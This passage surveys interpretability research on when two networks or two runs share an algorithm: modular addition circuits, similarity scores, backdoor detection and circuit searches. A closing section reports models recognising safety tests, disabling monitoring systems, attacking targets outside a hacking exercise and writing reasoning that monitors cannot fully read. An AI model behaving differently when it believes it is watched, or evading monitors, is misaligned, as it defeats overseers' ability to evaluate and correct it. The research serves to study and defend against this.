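The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

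The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, at a distance from the centre that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, all the pairs that add up to 6 have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, for example, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do with absolute values. Computing them doesn't require multiplying one input by another, because |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

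The pizza's score for c is approximately the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor makes some sums harder than others:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for 6 | Pizza's score for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 + 6 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 0 + 6 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is 8. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

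Zhong and colleagues found that a network that could learn how much attention to give each position in the input seemed to use the clock algorithm, while one with fixed, equal attention seemed to use the pizza algorithm. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula about 75%. When the researchers kept only the three main circles, this network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the network with learned attention still got every answer right.

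If we count multiplication and absolute value as basic operations, the two algorithms are not strongly equivalent. They also make different mistakes when part of the network is missing, which is a good practical reason to treat them as different.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network follow the same, more abstract algorithm. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

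This exact method doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but several circles can do something similar. Each circle gives high scores to the right answer and its neighbours on that circle. The neighbours usually differ between circles, so the right answer gets the highest total when the network adds up the scores. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for the right answer to score clearly higher than the others grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The number of circles in trained clock, pizza and simpler networks grew in about the same way.

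McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can be very different in detail, so their claim doesn't contradict the original one. We learn something about the networks from it, since a network that memorised a table of answers wouldn't fit. But the claim is very broad, and they note that their proof covers any unit whose response follows a sine wave. We also can't use it to predict which sums will fail if we remove some of the circles, because it leaves out the step where one network multiplies and the other averages.

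In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers go further and deny that the trained networks differ in that step. They studied the total each unit computes just after attention, before ReLU. This total is roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are angles the unit has learned. If φ equals ψ in every unit, the totals depend only on the average of the two points, as in the pizza algorithm.

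The two angles were usually close in networks with either kind of attention. The researchers also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks. In the group of units they examined in each network, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled nearly the same disc. If the clock network had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would have landed on the same point, and the points would have formed a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

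The disc is good evidence against a pure clock at that stage. But similar shapes in one layer don't show that the rest of the two networks works the same way, and Zhong and colleagues found that removing circles affected the networks differently. So the dispute is partly about what the networks do, and choosing a level of description can't settle that part.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

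Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. In their terms, an interpretation is a simpler causal model that abstracts the part of a network responsible for a task, and an implementation is anything the interpretation describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

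Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, using a score they call congruity:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its answers.
2. Start with a variant of network 1. Check whether the other variant of network 1 is at least as close to it as a variant of network 2 is. Record 1 if so and 0 if not.
3. Do the same starting with a variant of network 2.
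4. Repeat these steps n times and add up the results to get s. The congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Two networks are close if a linear map can predict each one's activations accurately from the other's. If the networks use different algorithms, each network's own variants should always be closer, so s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If the variants are impossible to tell apart, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is about n and the congruity is about 1. If a network's own variants are closer three quarters of the time, the congruity is 0.5.

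Adding the two sets of results together can hide a large difference between them. Suppose network 1's variants are nearly identical, while network 2's are scattered widely around them. Network 1's variants are then always closer to each other than to network 2's, but network 2's variants are also always closer to network 1's than to each other. As a result, s equals n and the congruity is a perfect 1, even if no variant of one network resembles any variant of the other. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the two totals separately.

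Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two procedures look for repeated numbers. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

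They turned each of the six procedures into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers. The training pushed each variant to respond to interventions as its procedure predicted. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that shared a procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the four sorting procedures and only 0.01 between sorting procedures and the other two. The score therefore reflected both differences between individual procedures and the broader similarity among the sorting ones.

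Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on indirect object identification, the earlier task with Ann and Bob. Other researchers had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 solve it with the same circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share a different circuit. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the activations of attention heads outside its circuit with activations from a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them.

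This agrees with the earlier findings, but models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A harder test would compare models from different families that use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva also couldn't explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between how GPT-2 predicts the next word-piece in ordinary text and how it names parts of speech. That is higher than the average for the sorting procedures, although the two tasks seem much less alike. If we counted all pairs above some cut-off as the same algorithm, we would also run into the quicksort problem, because A could match B, and B could match C, without A matching C.

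### Why the level has to come first

Sun and Toneva prove that if we may choose any level of description, all networks with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent. We can describe each network as a single step from input to output, which makes the descriptions identical. We can also imagine a larger network that runs two of them side by side and averages their outputs. Each of the two is then a simplified description of the larger network.

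We therefore have to fix the variables and the permitted maps before comparing. When we calculate congruity, we do this by deciding which changes may produce a variant. Suppose one program squares 4 by adding 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 and another by adding 7 + 5 + 3 + 1. The two programs have the same set of variants if variants may add the odd numbers in any order, but not if variants must keep the same running totals. So we still have to decide which differences matter, even though congruity doesn't require us to name an algorithm.

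We also have to know which parts we can safely change. Sun and Toneva say it is enough to find parts we can remove individually without affecting the network's behaviour, which is easier than finding the smallest working circuit. But this can fail when one part backs up another, as in the earlier network with two copies of X.

### Comparing weights

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare networks using only their weights, so they need no variants or test inputs. Simply matching the weights would fail because two networks can have the same units in a different order, or spread the same calculation over different units. They avoid this problem by using multilinear networks, which multiply weighted sums together instead of applying a function such as ReLU. Each output is then a polynomial, and two networks with different weights can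 have the same polynomial.

Tensor similarity is a score like the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 exactly when one network's outputs are always the same positive multiple of the other's. The score reflects how well the outputs would agree on random inputs drawn from a bell curve, but a computer can calculate it from the weights without running either network.

They describe this as checking for "identical internal logic", but a score of 1 shows only that the networks compute the same function, up to scale. For example, one network could compute x₁² − x₂² with a single multiplication, of x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂, while another could use two, squaring each input and then subtracting. Their tensor similarity is 1, but like the circuits M and M*, they reach the same answers through different intermediate values. A frozen network compared with itself also always scores 1, so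 we can't use the score to determine whether two runs of that network differ.

Tensor similarity has the advantage of covering inputs nobody thought to test. The researchers trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The network learned this backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, and answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, but its accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81%.

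The measure of how clearly a method detected the change was the average similarity between versions of the network from the same phase of training, minus the average similarity between versions from before the backdoor and versions from after it. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave only 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the part of the calculation that scores the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but a tester would have to know about the diamond to do that.

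Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't be used on most leading models, because those models aren't multilinear. They argue that multilinear models may perform nearly as well, but the language model they tested had only two layers.

### Swapping activations between networks

*Model Alignment Search* extends interchange interventions to pairs of networks. The method learns reversible linear maps that align part of one network's activations with part of another's, so that a value from one network can replace the matching value in the other. In a counting task, the researchers used it to transfer the number of items between networks trained from different random seeds. We might copy a count of 5 into a network that has processed only 3 items, then check whether it continues counting from 5.

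A successful transfer is evidence that both networks use a count, but they may compute it through different steps. The earlier problem with parasite features also applies, because a linear map might connect an unused signal in one network to something that controls the other's output.

The three methods can give different results for the same pair of networks. The two networks that compute x₁² − x₂² have a tensor similarity of 1, and we could swap their final answers. But we couldn't swap x₁², because the network with a single multiplication never computes it. Their congruity would depend on whether the variants had to keep computing the two squares separately.

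The measures could disagree in the opposite direction about the house-number network before and after the backdoor. Congruity and activation swaps rely on sample inputs, so they could miss the change if no sample contained a black diamond, while tensor similarity could still detect it. But differences that don't matter in practice can also lower tensor similarity. Two networks might agree on every real photograph and still get a low score because they respond differently to random noise.

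Swapping activations might also help settle the dispute about the clock and the pizza. A reversible linear map can stretch or rotate a disc but can't turn it into a circle. If the clock network has already added the angles after attention, it should be impossible to exactly swap all its activations there with those of a pizza network. If both networks have only averaged the points, the swap could work, and we could then check whether the later layers give the right answer.

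## How can two runs of one network be compared?

Two runs of one network use the same weights, so we can copy activations from one run into the other without first matching directions between them, as we would have to with two different networks. But we learn little from a successful copy unless we have some idea of what information the copied activations carry, so the comparison starts with a hypothesis about how the network works.

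### Swaps in both directions

Li and colleagues sort inputs by whether swaps between them succeed. They start with an algorithm and an alignment, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. Two inputs are interchange-consistent if every swap between their runs gives the output the algorithm predicts, whichever run supplies the value.

One method is to test every pair of inputs in a sample and draw a graph in which each input is a point and a line joins each consistent pair. Unlike a single interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score, the graph shows whether the inconsistent pairs are scattered at random or fall between distinct groups of inputs.

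In the simplest example, GPT-2 was trained to answer a logic question about six word-pieces. The question involves three comparisons, o₁, o₂ and o₃, each of a different pair of word-pieces. The right answer is yes if o₁ and o₂ are both true, or if o₃ is true.

Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a place in layer 7 where swapping this variable gave an IIA of about 78%. The graph suggested that this place carried only o₃. If so, a swap should fail only when o₃ is false in the source and the two inputs differ in whether o₁ and o₂ are both true. When each comparison is true half the time, this happens in 3 of 16 swaps, giving an IIA of 81%, close to the measured value.

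### Why consistent pairs don't sort runs into kinds

Consider three inputs to this network, and suppose that the place in layer 7 does carry only o₃:

| Input | o₁ and o₂ both true? | o₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | false | no |
| 2 | no | true | yes |
| 3 | yes | true | yes |

The crude hypothesis predicts that every swap will produce the source's answer. The network actually combines o₃ from the source with o₁ and o₂ from the base:

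| Source | Base | Predicted | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 2 | no | no |
| 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 3 | no | yes |

Input 2 is consistent with both input 1 and input 3, but inputs 1 and 3 aren't consistent with each other. The relation is symmetric because it requires both swaps to succeed, but it isn't transitive, so it can't sort runs into kinds of reasoning, just as small differences between versions of quicksort couldn't sort programs into algorithms.

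Li and colleagues instead look for clusters in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent. Finding the largest such cluster is computationally hard, so their program grows a cluster from each of the ten best-connected inputs, keeps the largest, removes it from the graph and searches again. An input like number 2, which could join either cluster, goes to whichever the program finds first. In the logic task, o₁ and o₂ were both true for the inputs in one cluster but not for those in the other.

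Li and colleagues next treated "o₁ and o₂" as a single variable and used DAS to find a place where its IIA was nearly perfect. At an earlier place, where the match was worse, the same analysis separated the inputs by the value of o₁. They concluded that the network computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, rather than (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), which always gives the same answer. On this account, every run follows one formula, and the clusters appeared because the crude hypothesis left out a variable, not because the network reasons in two ways.

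The evidence for that formula is good but indirect. Li and colleagues do not report searching for the rival formula's own intermediate values, such as "o₁ or o₃", and in the small XOR network, two algorithms both reached an IIA of 100%.

Interchange consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for two runs to share a mechanism. An adding run and a multiplying run of the squaring program can be consistent even though they use different mechanisms. Suppose both branches store their result in the same memory cell before printing it. The two runs are then interchange-consistent under any hypothesis whose only variable is that stored result, because copying it from one run to the other always changes the printed answer as predicted.

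### Swaps that should change nothing

Some consistent pairs aren't good evidence for the hypothesis. When o₁ and o₂ are both true, the right answer is always yes, so swaps among these inputs would pass even if the network never used the swapped activations.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used the same kind of graph but had a safeguard against this. It tested all the swaps among 1,000 examples of a language task and looked for the largest group in which every pair was consistent. It counted a group only if at least one swap was "impactful", meaning the algorithm predicted it would change the answer. In the logic task, the cluster with inputs like 1 and 2 would qualify, but the cluster in which every answer is yes would not.

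The safeguard also matters for Li and colleagues' experiment with RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one fact a model recalls without changing others. They used a version of DAS to look for the part of Llama-3.1's activations that encodes a city's language, separately from its country, continent and time zone. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. The graph contained a cluster of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, while the remaining cities had a very low IIA.

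Li and colleagues conclude that the method found a few coarse language groups, not language in general. Even that conclusion may be too strong. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so these swaps would succeed even if the activations the method found had no effect on the answer. The failed swaps between cities with different languages are more informative, because they show that the method didn't isolate the variable for language.

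### Finding an item in a list

In the third experiment, a hypothesis works for some inputs and fails for others. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights, lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and then looks up the name at that position.

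Only 24% of pairs were consistent with this hypothesis. The main cluster contained questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the six in between mostly fell outside it. To check that this wasn't an accident of the sample, Li and colleagues used position alone to predict which new inputs would belong to the cluster. Among the inputs this rule selected, 90% of swaps succeeded and 81% of pairs were consistent. The share of consistent pairs is lower because each pair needs two successful swaps, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. When they used a rule based on the model's activations instead, 98% of swaps succeeded.

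The experiment built on Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, who had already found that position works best at the ends of a list. They also identified what the model uses in the middle. They proposed three mechanisms and designed swaps for which each one predicts a different answer. For example:

- **Base:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
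- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activations at the end of the source prompt into the base run, just before the model retrieves its answer.

| What the copied activations carry | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| The position of the relevant statement (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
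| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The pointer is easy to confuse with the answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was a word missing from the base, such as "cod". The model didn't give the new word when they copied the activations from the layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied them from the next layer. So the earlier activations seem to have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base.

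In lists of twenty statements, position almost completely determined the answer for statements at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, though many of the others came from statements near the right position. The other two mechanisms mattered more there. The model relied mainly on the pointer when the answer came first in its statement, and mainly on the word in the question when the answer came last. This makes sense because a language model's attention can't reach later words, so the activations at the first word of a statement can't include anything about the rest of it.

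Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each statement a score. Position adds a hump centred on one statement, and the hump is wider when that statement is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two mechanisms adds a spike. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's probabilities after a swap, where 1 means identical. A version with position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all the statements as equally likely. The researchers found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

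Two runs can therefore use the same three mechanisms in different proportions. Questions about the third and fourth statements fall on opposite sides of Li and colleagues' boundary, but the model probably handles them similarly. Reporting how much each mechanism contributes to each run seems more accurate than deciding whether the runs are of the same kind.

### Algorithms that depend on the input

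Sometimes the best description of a network is an algorithm with branches, like our squaring program. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) build such descriptions by assigning different inputs to different causal models. For example, they imagine a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It adds x and y first if x is at most 3, y and z first if x is between 4 and 6, and all three at once if x is larger. For 2, 5 and 4, the intermediate value is 2 + 5 = 7, while for 5, 5 and 4 it is 5 + 4 = 9.

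To find out which model fits which inputs, they draw a graph for each model and give each pair of inputs a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the swaps succeed. They add inputs to a model's group, starting with the best connected, as long as the average weight stays above a chosen threshold. They then repeat this with the remaining inputs.

One of the candidate models is always a trivial one that computes the answer in a single step. It fits every input but doesn't explain how the network works. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a description by the share of inputs assigned to the other models. Requiring a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) usually leaves more inputs assigned to the trivial model.

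One test of this used GPT-2, trained to evaluate logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, all the single models and combinations covered every input.

These numbers call for some caution, because the procedure selects inputs on which each model succeeds and then scores the model on those same inputs. With enough models to choose from, we could cover most inputs by chance. Li and colleagues also predict which cluster new inputs will join, which is a useful check on this.

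The combinations also don't necessarily describe different methods, because many of the candidate models represent stages of one calculation, such as having the three numbers stored separately or having already added x and y. In the addition task, the early layers of GPT-2 matched the models in which nothing had been added, and the last layer matched only the model with the complete sum. In the layers between, each model fitted only some of the swaps. Two runs could differ at layer 7 because one has already added x and y while the other adds them a layer or two later. We would have to compare the runs at several layers to tell a difference in timing from a difference in method.

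### Comparing the parts that each run uses

We could compare circuits to avoid choosing an algorithm. A typical circuit search scores each connection between components by how much it affects the output, then keeps only the highest-scoring ones. To test the circuit, researchers replace the activations sent along all other connections and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

But most methods average the scores over a whole dataset, so they return a single circuit even if the inputs use different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits from Llama-3.1 on a scale where 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit:

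| Circuit found using | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found in the mixed data works on both tasks, but almost all of its connections come from one or both of the separate circuits. A high score therefore doesn't show that all the inputs use the same mechanism.

Rai and colleagues also compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. They counted any loss larger than the noise as a failure, so some of these failures may be minor, but others were large. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on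 questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more connections than circuits for distant ones, which supports the idea that the mix of mechanisms changes gradually along the list.

Two runs can use the same components without doing the same computation. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found attention heads that play a part in many prompts but receive different signals from earlier components. In contrast, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that, for a given task, prompts with examples and prompts with instructions share on average 73% of one type of attention head, and that these heads produce the same outputs for both, so this overlap probably does reflect a shared step.

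Their method traces a single run. For each important attention head, it finds a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending where it does, then traces the components that produced those signals. On indirect object identification, the task with Ann and Bob, the traces formed clusters. The clusters depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2, and on finer details of wording in a small Pythia model. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, many components were the same but the signals were often specific to one language. The signals may differ only in format while the model's method stays the same, since two different signals could carry the same information to a head.

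### Different circuits, same computation

Different circuits do not necessarily mean different reasoning. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They divided words into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training data. For each band and a mixed control, they searched for a circuit three times, using fresh examples each time. Across five Pythia models, this produced 75 circuits.

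The circuits looked very different. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of all the connections that appeared in either. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search.

The researchers then took the connections common to all the bands and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. If the added connections had belonged to a mechanism specific to rare words, for example, they should have helped much less with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the models have several routes that can do the same job, and that small differences in the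 examples determine which one the search keeps.

They also swapped activations between bands and reached an IIA of at least 94% in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24 in one model), where the activations may already contain the answer. Copying a finished answer would work however the network had found it, as copying the stored result did in the squaring program.

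A search that never finds differences would also produce these results, so the researchers tested theirs on the six small networks they had trained to copy after one cue and use a memorised table after another. This time, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for different rules. The search can therefore detect two mechanisms this separate, but it might miss a subtler difference in a language model.

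The bands still differed in how late the models reached their final answer, which was 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common words. The runs seem to use the same method but finish it at different layers.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way if they had to document it under the European Union's AI Act. Mahale searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification and varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what to substitute for removed activations and how to measure success. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

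The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common description of the behaviour, from 41% of the combinations, was a large circuit centred on the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was a small circuit centred on the late layers.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits were right on the same examples, using the measure from Bayat Makou and colleagues. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that these circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

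| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Mainly the words in the prompts | Mainly the method of analysis |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a sequence | Indirect object identification |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, in the four larger models | From 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78% to 93%, in the four larger models | 60% |

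Much of the difference probably comes from the quality of the circuits. About a third of Mahale's contained only 10 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits had an accuracy of about 51%. If the test is a choice between two names, that is no better than guessing, and we shouldn't expect two such circuits to agree. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose settings that kept their circuits' behaviour close to the full model's.

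Poor circuits can't be the whole explanation, because Mahale found a kappa below 0.05 at every size, including those with 95% accuracy. But at that accuracy, two circuits would agree on just over 90% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, and Mahale measured 92%. The low kappa therefore means that the circuits' few mistakes differ, which may have more to do with the replaced activations than with how the intact network reasons.

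The same calculation weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' arguments. In the four larger models, their circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy. Circuits that made unrelated mistakes at those rates would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples, almost the same range they observed. Their case that the circuits share a computation depends mainly on the transfer of connections between bands, and Mahale reports no comparable test.

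The studies also varied different things. Mahale analysed one network on one task, so most of the differences between the circuits must come from the analysis rather than from the runs. We should therefore compare a circuit from one run with a circuit from another only if we used the same settings for both. The circuits may behave differently once they are cut out of the network, but this doesn't show that the network itself switches between thousands of mechanisms.

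Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches gave different circuits even with the same settings. We therefore also need to repeat the search for each type of input and test the circuits found for one type on the other. To see how much real disagreement remains, we could calculate kappa for the circuits Bayat Makou's team found and run the team's transfer test on Mahale's most accurate circuits.

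## Does reasoning seen in testing carry over to deployment?

Circuit searches and activation swaps compare runs that researchers can choose and repeat, but developers usually want to know about runs that haven't happened yet. They see a model behave well in tests, find or assume a reason for it, and infer that it will behave well in deployment because the same reason will apply.

This inference can fail even if the tests were accurate. The model might switch to a different mechanism in deployment, as the squaring program does when its flag changes. Or the same mechanism might receive an input it can't handle, as the adding branch does when someone enters 2,000. Only the switch is a change of reasoning, but a developer has to worry about both failures.

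### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in use only if its input contains some sign that the test is over, and language models do detect such signs. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 recognised evaluations at a significant rate and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

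OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, describes a test based on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra continued each task with simulated tools. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% for the original conversations.

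Astra took a seriously misaligned action, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 runs, and Sol did so in 73. The difference was about as large when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test. So Astra's better record probably doesn't depend on the cases where it wrote that it was being tested, though it may have recognized other tests without saying so.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found written signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Anthropic had gone further in October 2025, withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised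 them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute didn't yet know whether Astra was doing this.

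A model may recognise that it is being tested and still reason as it usually does, just as someone who knows she is sitting an exam may still do the sums in her usual way. To find out whether recognition matters, we would have to change whether the model thinks it is being tested, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI instead had another model read Astra's written reasoning and flag cases where thoughts about oversight seemed to lead to the action. OpenAI acknowledges that this isn't a causal test and depends on interpreting what Astra wrote.

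### How much written reasoning reveals

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model takes it as input when generating what follows. But something that doesn't appear in the text may also influence the answer.

OpenAI checks for this with interventions, such as adding a hint to a question and measuring whether the model's answers change. A second model, the monitor, then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score depends on how often the monitor detects a real influence and how often it correctly reports none.

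Monitors did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those tests, the experimenters' change shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of the change. In one of the two sets, which involved health questions and a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so an influence missing from the reasoning isn't necessarily one that the model is hiding.

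It is hard to tell whether a hint influenced any single run. Suppose a model answers B in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 50 of 100 with one. If the hint never changes a B answer to another answer, it accounts for 20 of the 50 B answers, but we can't tell from the totals which 20. In the other 30, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations, where someone reading the text can't see it. It has more control over what it writes, too. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol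 and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra could also write as though it were thinking about a different question.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide steps it needed inside text about something else. On problems too hard for the model to solve without writing, the chain of thought should therefore still contain much of the reasoning. The chain of thought is good evidence that the model considered what it wrote down, but weak evidence that nothing else affected the answer, so two runs with similar chains of thought may have reached their answers differently.

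### When two inputs always agree

Experiments on activations don't depend on what the model writes, but they can identify the wrong cause if the test inputs are too similar. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but ignore x₂. One internal unit, h, copies x₁, and the output copies h.

Suppose we test it only on 0, 0 and 1, 1. Someone proposes that the output depends on x₂ instead. In this algorithm, an intermediate variable copies x₂ and the output copies the intermediate variable, which we match to h. We can check the proposal by running both tests and by forcing h to each value:

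| Inputs | Intervention | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | force h to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | force h to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | none | 1 | 0 |

The false algorithm passes every check on the tested inputs and fails only on the untested input in the last row. Each of its variables corresponds to a single input or unit, so a rule that allows only simple maps wouldn't exclude it.

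We could restrict the match with the condition "valid only when x₁ equals x₂". The match would then give correct predictions, which may be enough for someone who knows the condition will hold in use. But it would still give the wrong reason for the output.

The same mistake could happen in a safety test. Let x₁ be 1 if a conversation looks like a test, x₂ be 1 if the request is harmful, and the output be 1 if the model refuses. Suppose every harmful request in the experiment looks like a test and every harmless one looks like ordinary use. A model that refuses whenever the conversation looks like a test will then seem to refuse because the requests are harmful. In deployment, a harmful request that looks ordinary has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the model complies.

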